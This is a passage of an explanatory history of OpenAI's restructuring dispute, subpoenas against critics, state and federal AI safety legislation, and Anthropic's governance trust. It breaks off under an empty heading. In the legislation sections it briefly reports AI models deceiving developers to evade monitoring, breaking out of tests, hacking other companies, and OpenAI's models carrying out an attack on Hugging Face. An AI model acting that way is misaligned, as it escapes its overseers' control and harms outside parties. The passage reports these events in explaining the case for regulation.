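By the end of 2024, the critics were opposing a larger change, OpenAI's plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the charity would no longer control. Investors had reportedly disliked the charity's power since its directors used it to fire Altman in November 2023, so the plan was partly a result of that crisis.

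Musk, who was already suing OpenAI, asked the court to block the plan. His lawsuit gave other opponents a quick way to put their arguments before a judge, but anyone who helped him risked looking like a competitor's agent.

In December 2024 Encode, a small policy nonprofit that Sneha Revanur founded in 2020 at the age of 15, asked to submit an amicus brief, a document in which an outsider advises the court, in Musk's lawsuit. *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) supported, according to its full title, only "the part" of Musk's request that concerned the restructuring. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the brief. In March 2025 she refused to block the restructuring before a trial, calling such a step an extraordinary measure, but offered to hold the trial early because of "the public interest at stake", Courthouse News reported.

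On 11 April, twelve former OpenAI employees, represented by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, asked to be heard in the same court. Most had worked on safety or policy, according to Goldman's *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025) quotes their central claim, that the charity would "fundamentally violate its mission" by giving up control. NBC San Diego reported that they also argued the change would betray employees and donors who had relied on OpenAI's commitments. Unlike Encode, they could speak about this from experience.

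One of the twelve was Todor Markov, who had accused Altman of lying about the exit contracts. In the same declaration he called OpenAI's charter a "smoke screen" that attracted idealistic staff without restraining the company. Markov had financial interests on both sides of the case. He worked for Anthropic by then, but he told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI shares, which could lose value if Musk won.

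OpenAI replied that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its proposed public benefit corporation would have the same structure as Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work".

The judge rejected the brief three weeks later. In a footnote to *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss*, Gonzalez Rogers (2025) explained that it consisted of factual assertions and did not help her with the legal questions. The timing probably made the difference, because she was ruling on OpenAI's request to dismiss Musk's claims. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and asks only whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so more facts could not help her. Encode had written instead about the public interest, which a judge weighs before blocking a transaction.

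So the former employees' knowledge of OpenAI, their main advantage over other critics, was of no use to the court in that form. A year later Rosie Campbell, one of the twelve, testified for Musk at the trial.

The former employees had also associated themselves with Musk more closely than Encode had. Formally, they supported him only in opposing OpenAI's attempt to have his claims dismissed, but readers saw headlines such as Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025).

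### Not For Private Gain

Six days after the twelve went to court, a broader group of critics, acting independently of Musk, wrote to Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They published the 25-page letter, Not for Private Gain (2025), the following week, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*. The signers were two organisations and 35 people, including ten former OpenAI employees, three Nobel laureates, several law professors and representatives of nonprofits.

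Each group supplied something the others lacked. Page Hedley, who had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics in 2017 and 2018, was a co-author (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2025, *Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI’s Latest Corporate Governance Pivot*). Former employees like him could describe the promises that had drawn people to OpenAI, and the law professors knew how to turn those promises into legal duties. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, had experience with legislative campaigns from working on SB 1047 for the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. Tyler Whitmer, the lawyer who had filed Encode's brief, also signed.

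Addressing the letter to the attorneys general mattered because they could act for the charity's beneficiaries without Musk, who Gonzalez Rogers had ruled had no standing to sue on the charity's behalf. Five of the twelve former employees from the court brief also signed the letter, as did Lessig, so at least some critics saw no conflict between the brief and the letter. The other seven may have had reasons unrelated to Musk for not signing.

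Not for Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI's legal purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, which is different from building AGI. Under the plan, the charity would get shares in the new company and spend its money on health care, education and science. The signers thought no price could make up for the charity's loss of control. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

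In its defence, OpenAI mainly argued that it needed ordinary shares to compete for investors and staff. The signers answered that its competitiveness mattered to the mission only if humanity would be better off with OpenAI reaching AGI first. The clearest reason to think so was that a charity controlled OpenAI, and OpenAI was proposing to remove that control.

In their letter, they also answered OpenAI's comparison with Anthropic. They held OpenAI to a higher standard because it had promised more and had benefited from donations and goodwill it received as a charity. They did not claim that a commercial company could never build AGI responsibly. Their argument is a good reply to the charge of hypocrisy, but it leaves open how much the charity's control was still worth after November 2023.

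The consumer group Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* was bleaker, stating that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit company "at least since November 2023", although the charity formally controlled it. The Not for Private Gain signers partly accepted the criticism. They asked the attorneys general to preserve the charity's control, but also to make sure its board had expertise, staff, a budget and prompt answers from management, much of which the directors who dismissed Altman had lacked.

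On 5 May OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control after all. Altman said the decision followed conversations with "civic leaders" and the offices of the two attorneys general, as Beaty (2025) reported. The letter's influence on the decision is unknown. A separate group of nonprofits and labour organisations had petitioned Bonta earlier in April, according to Fortune (2025). The attorneys general had the power to block the plan with or without the critics, but the critics gave them detailed legal arguments and evidence of public support for using that power.

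The campaign's leaders soon doubted how much they had won. In a second letter that month, Not for Private Gain called the announcement a possible step in the right direction, but warned that the charity could have much less power than the word "control" suggested. If the charity dismissed directors for favouring profit, their replacements would still have a duty to weigh shareholders' interests against the mission, and might decide the same way. Only large shareholders can sue to enforce the company's stated purpose, and in more than a decade there had been no reported case of such a suit in Delaware.

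The five signers of this letter therefore asked the attorneys general to have OpenAI put the mission first in the new company's founding document. They also wanted the charity to be able to dismiss the company's executives as well as its directors, or, failing that, another independent means of enforcement. The campaign helped the charity keep control of the company, and the final terms of October 2025 put the mission first on questions of safety and security. But the charity could remove only directors, so it no longer had the power to dismiss executives that the old board had used against Altman.

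### The OpenAI Files

On 18 June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project (run by Tyler Johnston) and the Tech Oversight Project, tried to widen the audience for these complaints by publishing the OpenAI Files, a collection of evidence from more than 200 sources. It had no signatories, but the sources included testimony from dozens of former employees, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025). *The OpenAI Files* (2025) groups the material under four headings: the restructuring, Altman's integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest. The two groups wanted OpenAI to keep its limits on investors' profits, put its mission first and accept stronger oversight.

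Much of the evidence came from earlier reporting, but gathering it was useful because former employees had spoken to different journalists at different times, and few legislators would have read all the articles. The campaigners were less cautious than most of the former staff. Sacha Haworth, the head of the Tech Oversight Project, said that Altman had "repeatedly lied to board members" and had "refused to invest in product safety". Altman denies the first claim. The second was an overstatement, since OpenAI had spent money on safety research, though less than it had promised.

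The groups got only part of what they wanted, because the October settlement did away with the limits on investors' profits.

### The subpoenas

One evening in August 2025, Calvin and his wife were sitting down to dinner when a sheriff's deputy arrived with a subpoena from OpenAI. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode, which had three full-time employees. The San Francisco Standard published the story in September, and Calvin gave a fuller account on X on 10 October. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Johnston and the Midas Project had also received subpoenas. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counted at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI that had received them. OpenAI had issued all of the subpoenas as part of its defence against Musk.

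OpenAI said it issued the subpoenas to find out whether competitors were behind its critics. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said that Encode's support for Musk in the lawsuit and its failure to fully disclose its funding raised "legitimate questions". He called subpoenas a standard way of gathering information. The Decoder reported that Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, accused the critics of continuing to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" over who paid them.

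That reason would justify some of the requests. A company being sued by a competitor can fairly ask whether a group supporting the lawsuit takes the competitor's money. OpenAI asked Encode for documents about any role Musk had played in founding it, and for communications with Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Musk had reportedly tried to involve Zuckerberg in a bid for OpenAI, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*. Calvin said no such documents existed.

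But OpenAI also asked for all of Encode's documents and communications about SB 53, a new California bill on AI safety, and the bill's "potential impact on OpenAI", according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. Johnston wrote that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". He said the demand he received amounted to a request for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

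Those requests fit Kwon's explanation poorly. Encode's conversations with legislators about SB 53 had little to do with whether OpenAI had broken promises to Musk. Johnston's contacts would have shown OpenAI which former employees were talking to its critics. OpenAI might have hoped to find a competitor's influence in this material, but it could have asked about funding first. Calvin believed OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. The breadth of the requests supports his view, though it does not prove what OpenAI intended.

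Answering the demands would also have cost Encode thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of dollars without free legal help, The Verge reported. Encode replied that it would hand over no documents because Musk did not fund it. Calvin told Goldman that OpenAI had not responded by October, which makes it harder to believe that the company badly needed the documents.

Calvin had avoided going into much detail until Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September, because he did not want a quarrel with OpenAI to distract from the bill. He said he gave more detail in October partly because of a post by Chris Lehane, who had advised Altman during the November 2023 crisis and now ran OpenAI's global affairs. Lehane wrote that the company had "worked to improve" SB 53.

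OpenAI had asked Newsom's office to treat a company as complying with the state's rules if it had signed a federal safety agreement or joined an international framework. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI from SB 53's main requirements. According to The Decoder, Kwon denied that OpenAI had opposed the bill and said it had only submitted comments on "harmonization with other standards". Both descriptions could be accurate, since the proposal would have aligned the state's rules with others partly by letting companies avoid the state's rules.

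Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, objected to the subpoenas on X, writing that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying "this doesn't seem great". He agreed that Musk was "out to get us", but thought OpenAI could fight him with information that was already public and could work constructively on SB 53. He warned against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". His criticism was harder to dismiss than an outsider's because he shared OpenAI's suspicion of Musk.

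Helen Toner joined the criticism, writing that OpenAI did some things well but condemning "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work". Despite the dispute, Calvin used OpenAI's products, considered some of its safety research "worthy of genuine praise" and believed that many of its employees cared about doing good.

The subpoenas worried people outside AI policy too. The Chronicle of Philanthropy listed the subpoenas among the reasons leaders of other nonprofits were uneasy about the new OpenAI Foundation. The foundation had come out of the restructuring with a fortune, and its name suggested it would be an ally.

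### Where the former employees went

Only a small minority of OpenAI's former staff joined this campaign openly. Eighteen signed at least one of four documents under their own names: the Right to Warn letter, the letter on SB 1047, the court brief and the first Not for Private Gain letter. By comparison, more than 500 former employees may have signed OpenAI's exit contract. Others may have contributed anonymously to news reports or the OpenAI Files, so eighteen is a count only of public critics.

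The November 2023 crisis cannot explain all of these signatures. Of the ten former employees who signed the first Not for Private Gain letter, seven left in 2024, but Hedley left in 2018, Nisan Stiennon in 2020 and Jacob Hilton in 2023. Two signers of the court brief, Saunders and Jeff Wu, may have had doubts about Altman's return from the start, since neither was on the published list of the staff letter's signers.

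Kokotajlo was the only person to sign all four documents. He had joined OpenAI hoping to influence it from inside, but within a year of leaving he had asked a governor, a federal judge and two attorneys general to restrain it. He also founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development.

Markov did not move nearly as far. He attacked OpenAI's leadership more harshly than most of the others, but did so as an employee of Anthropic, another AI company. Jan Leike had also gone to Anthropic, in the same month that he left OpenAI. Both men treated their distrust of OpenAI as a reason to do the work at a different company, as Dario Amodei had in 2020. Sutskever started his own AI company, and Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment firm that bet on AI's growth.

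The best-known people to leave in 2024 generally stayed out of the public campaign. Sutskever, Leike and Miles Brundage signed none of the four documents by name. Sutskever's mutual non-disparagement agreement may have been enough to keep him from signing. Leike had already made his criticisms public, and Brundage was more concerned with the industry as a whole.

Leaving on friendly terms also did not determine how someone would later treat OpenAI. Campbell signed the court brief a few months after thanking the company in her farewell message. Paul Christiano, who signed none of the four documents, came back in September 2026 as a director of the OpenAI Foundation.

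## From board seats to legislation

Open Philanthropy took a seat on OpenAI's board in 2017 so that people who worried about AI could influence the company from inside. After November 2023, two of the directors who had lost their seats said that governments would have to do the job. The push for regulation had begun well before the firing, however, and the bills now before Congress owe more to the behaviour of AI systems in 2026 than to the crisis. The crisis did give supporters of regulation a good example and some credible witnesses.

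### The directors' argument

Toner and McCauley (2024) published *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* in The Economist nine days after the news that OpenAI had closed its Superalignment team. They wrote that they had once hoped OpenAI's structure would be a blueprint for developing AI responsibly, but now thought that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and that governments should start building effective rules at once.

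Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley argued in The Economist that if any company could have governed itself safely, it would have been OpenAI, because a charity controlled it. They wrote that its failure therefore counted against companies with weaker structures too. They also stood by their decision to remove Altman, Business Insider reported. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that they did not accept this account of events, and pointed to the review they had commissioned from WilmerHale.

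One failure is weak evidence for a general rule, and a more careful board might have won. The directors' complaint against Altman was also mostly about honesty, which need not involve profit. But money helped decide the outcome. If a safeguard fails whenever a few part-time directors make ordinary mistakes, people who think AI could be catastrophic have good reason to want another safeguard.

Distrusting companies is not enough reason to trust governments. IAI's *We need to democratize AI*, an essay written when the directors had said almost nothing, argued that corporate accountability was too important to leave to a company's own board. But it also criticized "the sluggish bureaucracy of state regulation" and called for a more democratic form of corporate governance instead.

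The board's defeat suggests an advantage of legislation. OpenAI's charter bound only OpenAI, so the staff could threaten to take the same work to Microsoft, where the charity had no authority. A law covering every developer in the country would still have applied to them there. A regulator also keeps its powers if engineers resign. But legislation depends on politicians, whom the companies can lobby, and it can take years to pass.

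On 17 September 2024 Toner testified before the Senate subcommittee that also heard William Saunders. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) said that the leading companies treated AGI as an entirely serious goal. Many people there expected to reach it within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. Many also thought it could end in disaster. Yet there was no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model was, and she called the existing safety methods "bandaids". Investors and competitors pushed the companies to hurry, so at some of them the launch date determined how much safety work they did. She said her time on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

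She asked Congress for transparency requirements, research on measuring AI and making it safe, independent auditors, whistleblower protection, more technical experts in government, and clearer rules on who is liable for harm. In a TED talk that year, she also suggested reporting AI incidents the way airlines report crashes, according to OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI board member calls for audits of top AI companies*.

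Several of these proposals address problems she had faced as a director. She told the senators that without independent audits, lawmakers had to rely on what companies said about their own safety. The board had relied on Altman in the same way. But none of the six would have let an official stop a release or dismiss an executive, so in that respect she was asking for less power than the board had formally held. She called the measures "light-touch" and wanted Congress to prepare stronger oversight that it could introduce as AI advanced. That was a sensible first step if the old board's main problem had been a lack of information, but it would have done little about the board's other problem, which was that the company could survive the loss of its directors but not of its staff.

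Toner also answered the objection that regulation would let China take the lead in AI. She said that China already regulated AI, had economic troubles, and was far from overtaking the United States. Her argument is stronger for audits and reporting rules than for the limits on the speed of AI progress that members of Congress proposed two years later.

### Whether the crisis changed the strategy

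Governments were already working on AI policy when the board fired Altman. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a period when OpenAI was openly calling for powerful models to be licensed and the European Union was hurrying to adapt its AI Act to systems like ChatGPT. The European Commission had proposed that law in April 2021, and the EU finished it after the firing. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park two days later. A 2024 article in FT Chinese named these three measures as the foundations of AI regulation.

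California's work on AI legislation also began before the board crisis. In September 2023, state senator Scott Wiener published SB 294, an outline bill on safety testing and liability for the most advanced models. It was the forerunner of SB 1047.

People in AI safety were already seeking government action before the board crisis. Anthropic advocated regulation in Senate testimony in July 2023, as Amodei recalled in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Toner called for US government action a month before the firing, according to IMD's *OpenAI the future is looking great for AI less so for humanity*. Open Philanthropy had supported policy work as well as taking a seat on OpenAI's board. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start the Georgetown policy centre that Toner helped to found, nearly twice what it had given OpenAI.

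A few people did change their minds. McCauley had accepted self-governance as an experiment worth trying, and afterwards said it had not worked. Kokotajlo left OpenAI partly because of the crisis and was soon urging California to pass SB 1047. Tallinn had questioned such company structures while the crisis was still going on. Saunders is a less clear case because he had not linked his resignation to the firing. TechTarget reported that he told the senators that pressure to deploy quickly affected the whole industry, and said, "This is why a policy response is needed."

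These are individuals, some of whom had worked on policy before. They are much weaker evidence of a general change in strategy than, say, a large funder moving its money from company partnerships to lobbying and citing the crisis as the reason.

The crisis had a clearer effect on the arguments for regulation. It broke out while EU negotiators were deciding whether general-purpose AI models should face binding rules or, as France, Germany and Italy preferred, only codes of conduct. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, said the turmoil showed that governments could not rely on voluntary agreements. In December the negotiators agreed on binding rules. Parliament had already voted for such rules in June, so Benifei was using the crisis to support an existing position.

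What governments did over the next two years does not suggest that the crisis set off a move to regulation. The US federal government did less to regulate AI than before. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and CSIS says the federal government actively opposed the states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. International meetings shifted their focus from safety to investment and adoption. The states kept trying to regulate, but California's first attempt failed.

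Safety people did not abandon the companies either, as the later careers of Leike, Markov and Christiano show. For many of them, legislation was a way to influence the companies in addition to working from within.

### Three state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), state legislators then emphasized transparency more and liability less, partly in response to the controversy over the bill. Newsom signed SB 53 a year later. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53.

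| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, signed 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, signed 2025, then amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Published safety plan; yearly outside audit | Published safety framework; report with each new frontier model | Published safety framework |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
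| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff and contractors; anonymous internal channel | Protection for staff who manage serious risks; anonymous internal channel | No section of its own |
| Largest penalties | 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training; 30 percent for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million; $3 million for later violations |
| Dangerous models | Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban | No ban in the final version |

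Neither law that passed would have covered the incidents the former directors complained about. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and by most estimates GPT-4 used about a fifth of that. But the laws can be compared with the powers the directors lacked.

Above all, the directors lacked information. SB 53 requires a company to publish a safety report on a new frontier model no later than its release. A director in Toner's position might still learn of a launch from social media, but the safety report would be public by then. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though this probably does not cover a private remark to a colleague, like the one Murati attributed to Altman.

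The rules on incidents have larger gaps. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, points out that under both state laws a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident would cause the deaths, injuries or damage. Most of the events that companies must report also involve actual harm, with an exception for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

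The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how this could matter. Under SB 53, a loss of control is a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. The exception for deception would apply only if an official showed that the attack had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The 15-day reporting period also begins when the company discovers the incident, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

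SB 53's whistleblower rules come closest to something the directors could have used in 2023. Large developers must let employees who work on serious risks report dangers anonymously, and must share the reports with their officers and directors at least every quarter. They do not have to share a report with an executive who is accused in it. With such a channel, some of the evidence in Sutskever's memo might have reached the board earlier and from more than one person. But most of the memo was about how Altman treated his executives, which would not have qualified. The law protects employees who report to the authorities or within the company, but it does not give them the freedom to go to the press, which the Right to Warn signers had wanted as a last resort.

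The fines have shrunk a great deal. If a company spent $1 billion on the computing power to train a model and then broke the rules in a way that hurt people, SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of up to $100 million. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million, which a company of that size would hardly notice. New York's legislature had voted for fines of $10 million and $30 million before Hochul's changes. The laws that passed therefore rely mostly on publicity and the risk of embarrassment for a company that breaks a published promise.

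The companies' lobbying helps explain why the stricter provisions disappeared. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for amendments and then cautiously favoured it. Elon Musk, who owned another AI company, supported it outright. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI sought the alternative ways of complying that Calvin had criticised. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it.

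Both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final RAISE Act, though they said they would prefer a federal law. Greg Brockman, however, used his own money to become one of the main backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that chose the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target when Bores ran for Congress.

### Congress in 2026

For a time it looked as if Congress might weaken these laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a nearly 300-page draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could override three state laws on frontier developers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but thought overriding state laws would make it do more harm than good.

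Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees that summer, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

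By December there were three serious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is no longer formally a sponsor. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues observe that this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. Both bills leave the testing to independent organisations.

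The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. That would cover unreleased models like some of those involved in the Hugging Face attack. Developers would be liable if their models harmed outsiders through actions the developers had not intended. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

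The draft has one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, but emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately.

The sponsors justify their proposals mainly by citing recent events rather than OpenAI's board crisis. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Sara Jacobs as saying, "No industry gets to police itself." Toner and McCauley had made a similar argument, but her evidence was that companies' models were breaking out of tests and hacking other companies. Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) cites rogue AI agents and Congress's failure to regulate social media. After the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam tried to add rules on containing AI systems to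 the FRONTIER Act, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). Bullock dates the change in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities.

The companies' leaders have also been asking for rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the general pace of progress. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) adds that a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases. Also on 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people,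 under which companies would have to prove their safeguards before going further.

Like Toner and McCauley, Amodei wants the law to constrain AI companies, but he is more optimistic about what companies will do voluntarily. Toner and McCauley doubted that even a company with good intentions could be relied on to restrain itself. Amodei still believes in what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company attracts good staff and customers and so pushes its competitors to copy it. He says Anthropic's record supports this strategy, and he opposes stopping AI development. But companies can choose not to follow a good example, so he wants a law to bind those that don't.

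Anthropic has begun following parts of the plan voluntarily. It works with embedded evaluators, and Amodei says it delayed the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks. Karpf (2026) had already objected in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, to letting the industry regulate itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. A legal duty would partly meet this objection, because Anthropic could not drop it when it became expensive.

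### Whether the rules favour large companies

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the largest companies would get rules that suited them. He argued that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which a big company with one family of models can absorb but the many businesses that adapt small models for their own use cannot. Two months earlier, according to Hallas's *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026), Sacks had suggested that a researcher's much-publicised resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated". His cost argument deserves more attention because it would hold even if Amodei were sincere.

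If complying with a law cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on compliance, while a company with $50 million would spend 20 percent. Without an exemption for small developers, the law would protect the large company from competition by the small one.

Legislators can address much of this objection by exempting smaller companies. SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for which the same cost would be at most 2 percent of revenue. The June draft of the Great American AI Act set a much lower threshold of $50 million, so the objection is stronger there. Whether it applies to the MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals depends on where they set their thresholds.

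Exempting more small developers from a law would better address Sacks's objection, but the law would then do less about the dangers of smaller models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about these models, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. A reasonable compromise is to exempt small companies but still cover any model above a certain level of danger, whoever made it. That requires good tests, and Toner told the Senate in 2024 that the science behind them was extremely immature.

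Some of Amodei's proposals would also burden the leading companies most. A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build its successor would mainly affect a company whose models already do much of its research, and its competitors could use the time to catch up. Licensing is more likely to protect established companies, because they can afford to wait for approval and already know the officials.

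OpenAI, Google and Meta all fought SB 1047, though they could have afforded the audits it required. Their opposition counts against the idea that large companies simply want regulation because it keeps competitors out. OpenAI had been calling for licences only a year earlier, so a company's support for regulation in general is weak evidence of how it will respond to a particular bill.

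## Anthropic's governance under examination

Amodei wants a law to bind AI companies that will not restrain themselves. Anthropic's own means of restraint is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees without a financial stake who elect a majority of the company's board. The trust can be compared with OpenAI's old board, whose directors discussed a merger with Anthropic's leaders during the crisis. The trust predates the crisis. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a lawyers' account of it on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, appeared on 28 October 2023, three weeks before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman.

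### Shares and votes

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's business has been since 2025. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors have a duty to weigh this purpose, but that duty is weak on its own because shareholders could elect directors who care mostly about profit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to prevent that.

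The trust's power comes from a special class of shares, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the number started small and grew over time and as the company raised more money. Since February 2026 the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors, according to the company's final prospectus, cited in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

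On 19 November 2026, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO) that valued it at $1.5 trillion. It also created a special share for its seven founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed with the US securities regulator in October, describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Claim on profits |
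|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | 49.9 percent of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

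The general vote elects the other three directors and decides ordinary shareholder proposals. The founders win it whenever most of them agree, although they own only about a tenth of the company, according to figures in Lichtenberg's (2026) *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake, but this would not reduce their votes. If the founders cannot agree, their votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. The founders lose this voting power once their joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

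The trust can choose directors and give advice, but under the S-1 it has no authority over Anthropic's strategy or daily management, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Filling one of its four board seats requires additional approval, Zinner notes, so the trust can fill only three on its own.

### The trustees and their appointments

Four of the trust's five seats were filled at the time of the IPO. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs followed in October. The trustees own no shares in the company, according to Anthropic (2026), and serve one-year terms that the trust can renew without limit.

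Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, but Anthropic has some influence. Its founders helped select the first trustees, and when Fontaine joined, Anthropic wrote that the trustees consult the company about appointments. They must also notify the board's nominating committee in advance. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The notice gives her a chance to object, which is much weaker than a veto. The law scholar Kevin Frazier, interviewed for Stokel-Walker's *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026), called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

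Neither the four current trustees nor the directors they have chosen are known mainly for work on AI safety. Reed Hastings co-founded Netflix, Chris Liddell worked in the first Trump White House, and Vas Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis. When Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment, it stressed his experience of bringing new medicines to patients in a heavily regulated industry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The same criticism applied to OpenAI's board in March 2024. Directors with careers elsewhere have less reason to fear offending the AI industry, but they will find it harder to tell whether a company's executives are describing a model's dangers accurately.

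The trust has also been slow to use its power. Narasimhan's appointment in April 2026 seems to have given it a fourth director, but Jay Kreps, another of its directors, resigned in May. His seat was still empty on 7 October, as loops complained on LessWrong in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026). The six remaining directors were the trust's three, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The chief executive could break a tie. So for about five months the trust lacked the board majority it was entitled to.

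A vacant seat on Anthropic's trust helps the company's chief executive, whereas vacancies on OpenAI's board made it possible for four directors to dismiss Altman in 2023.

### Whether anyone can overrule the trust

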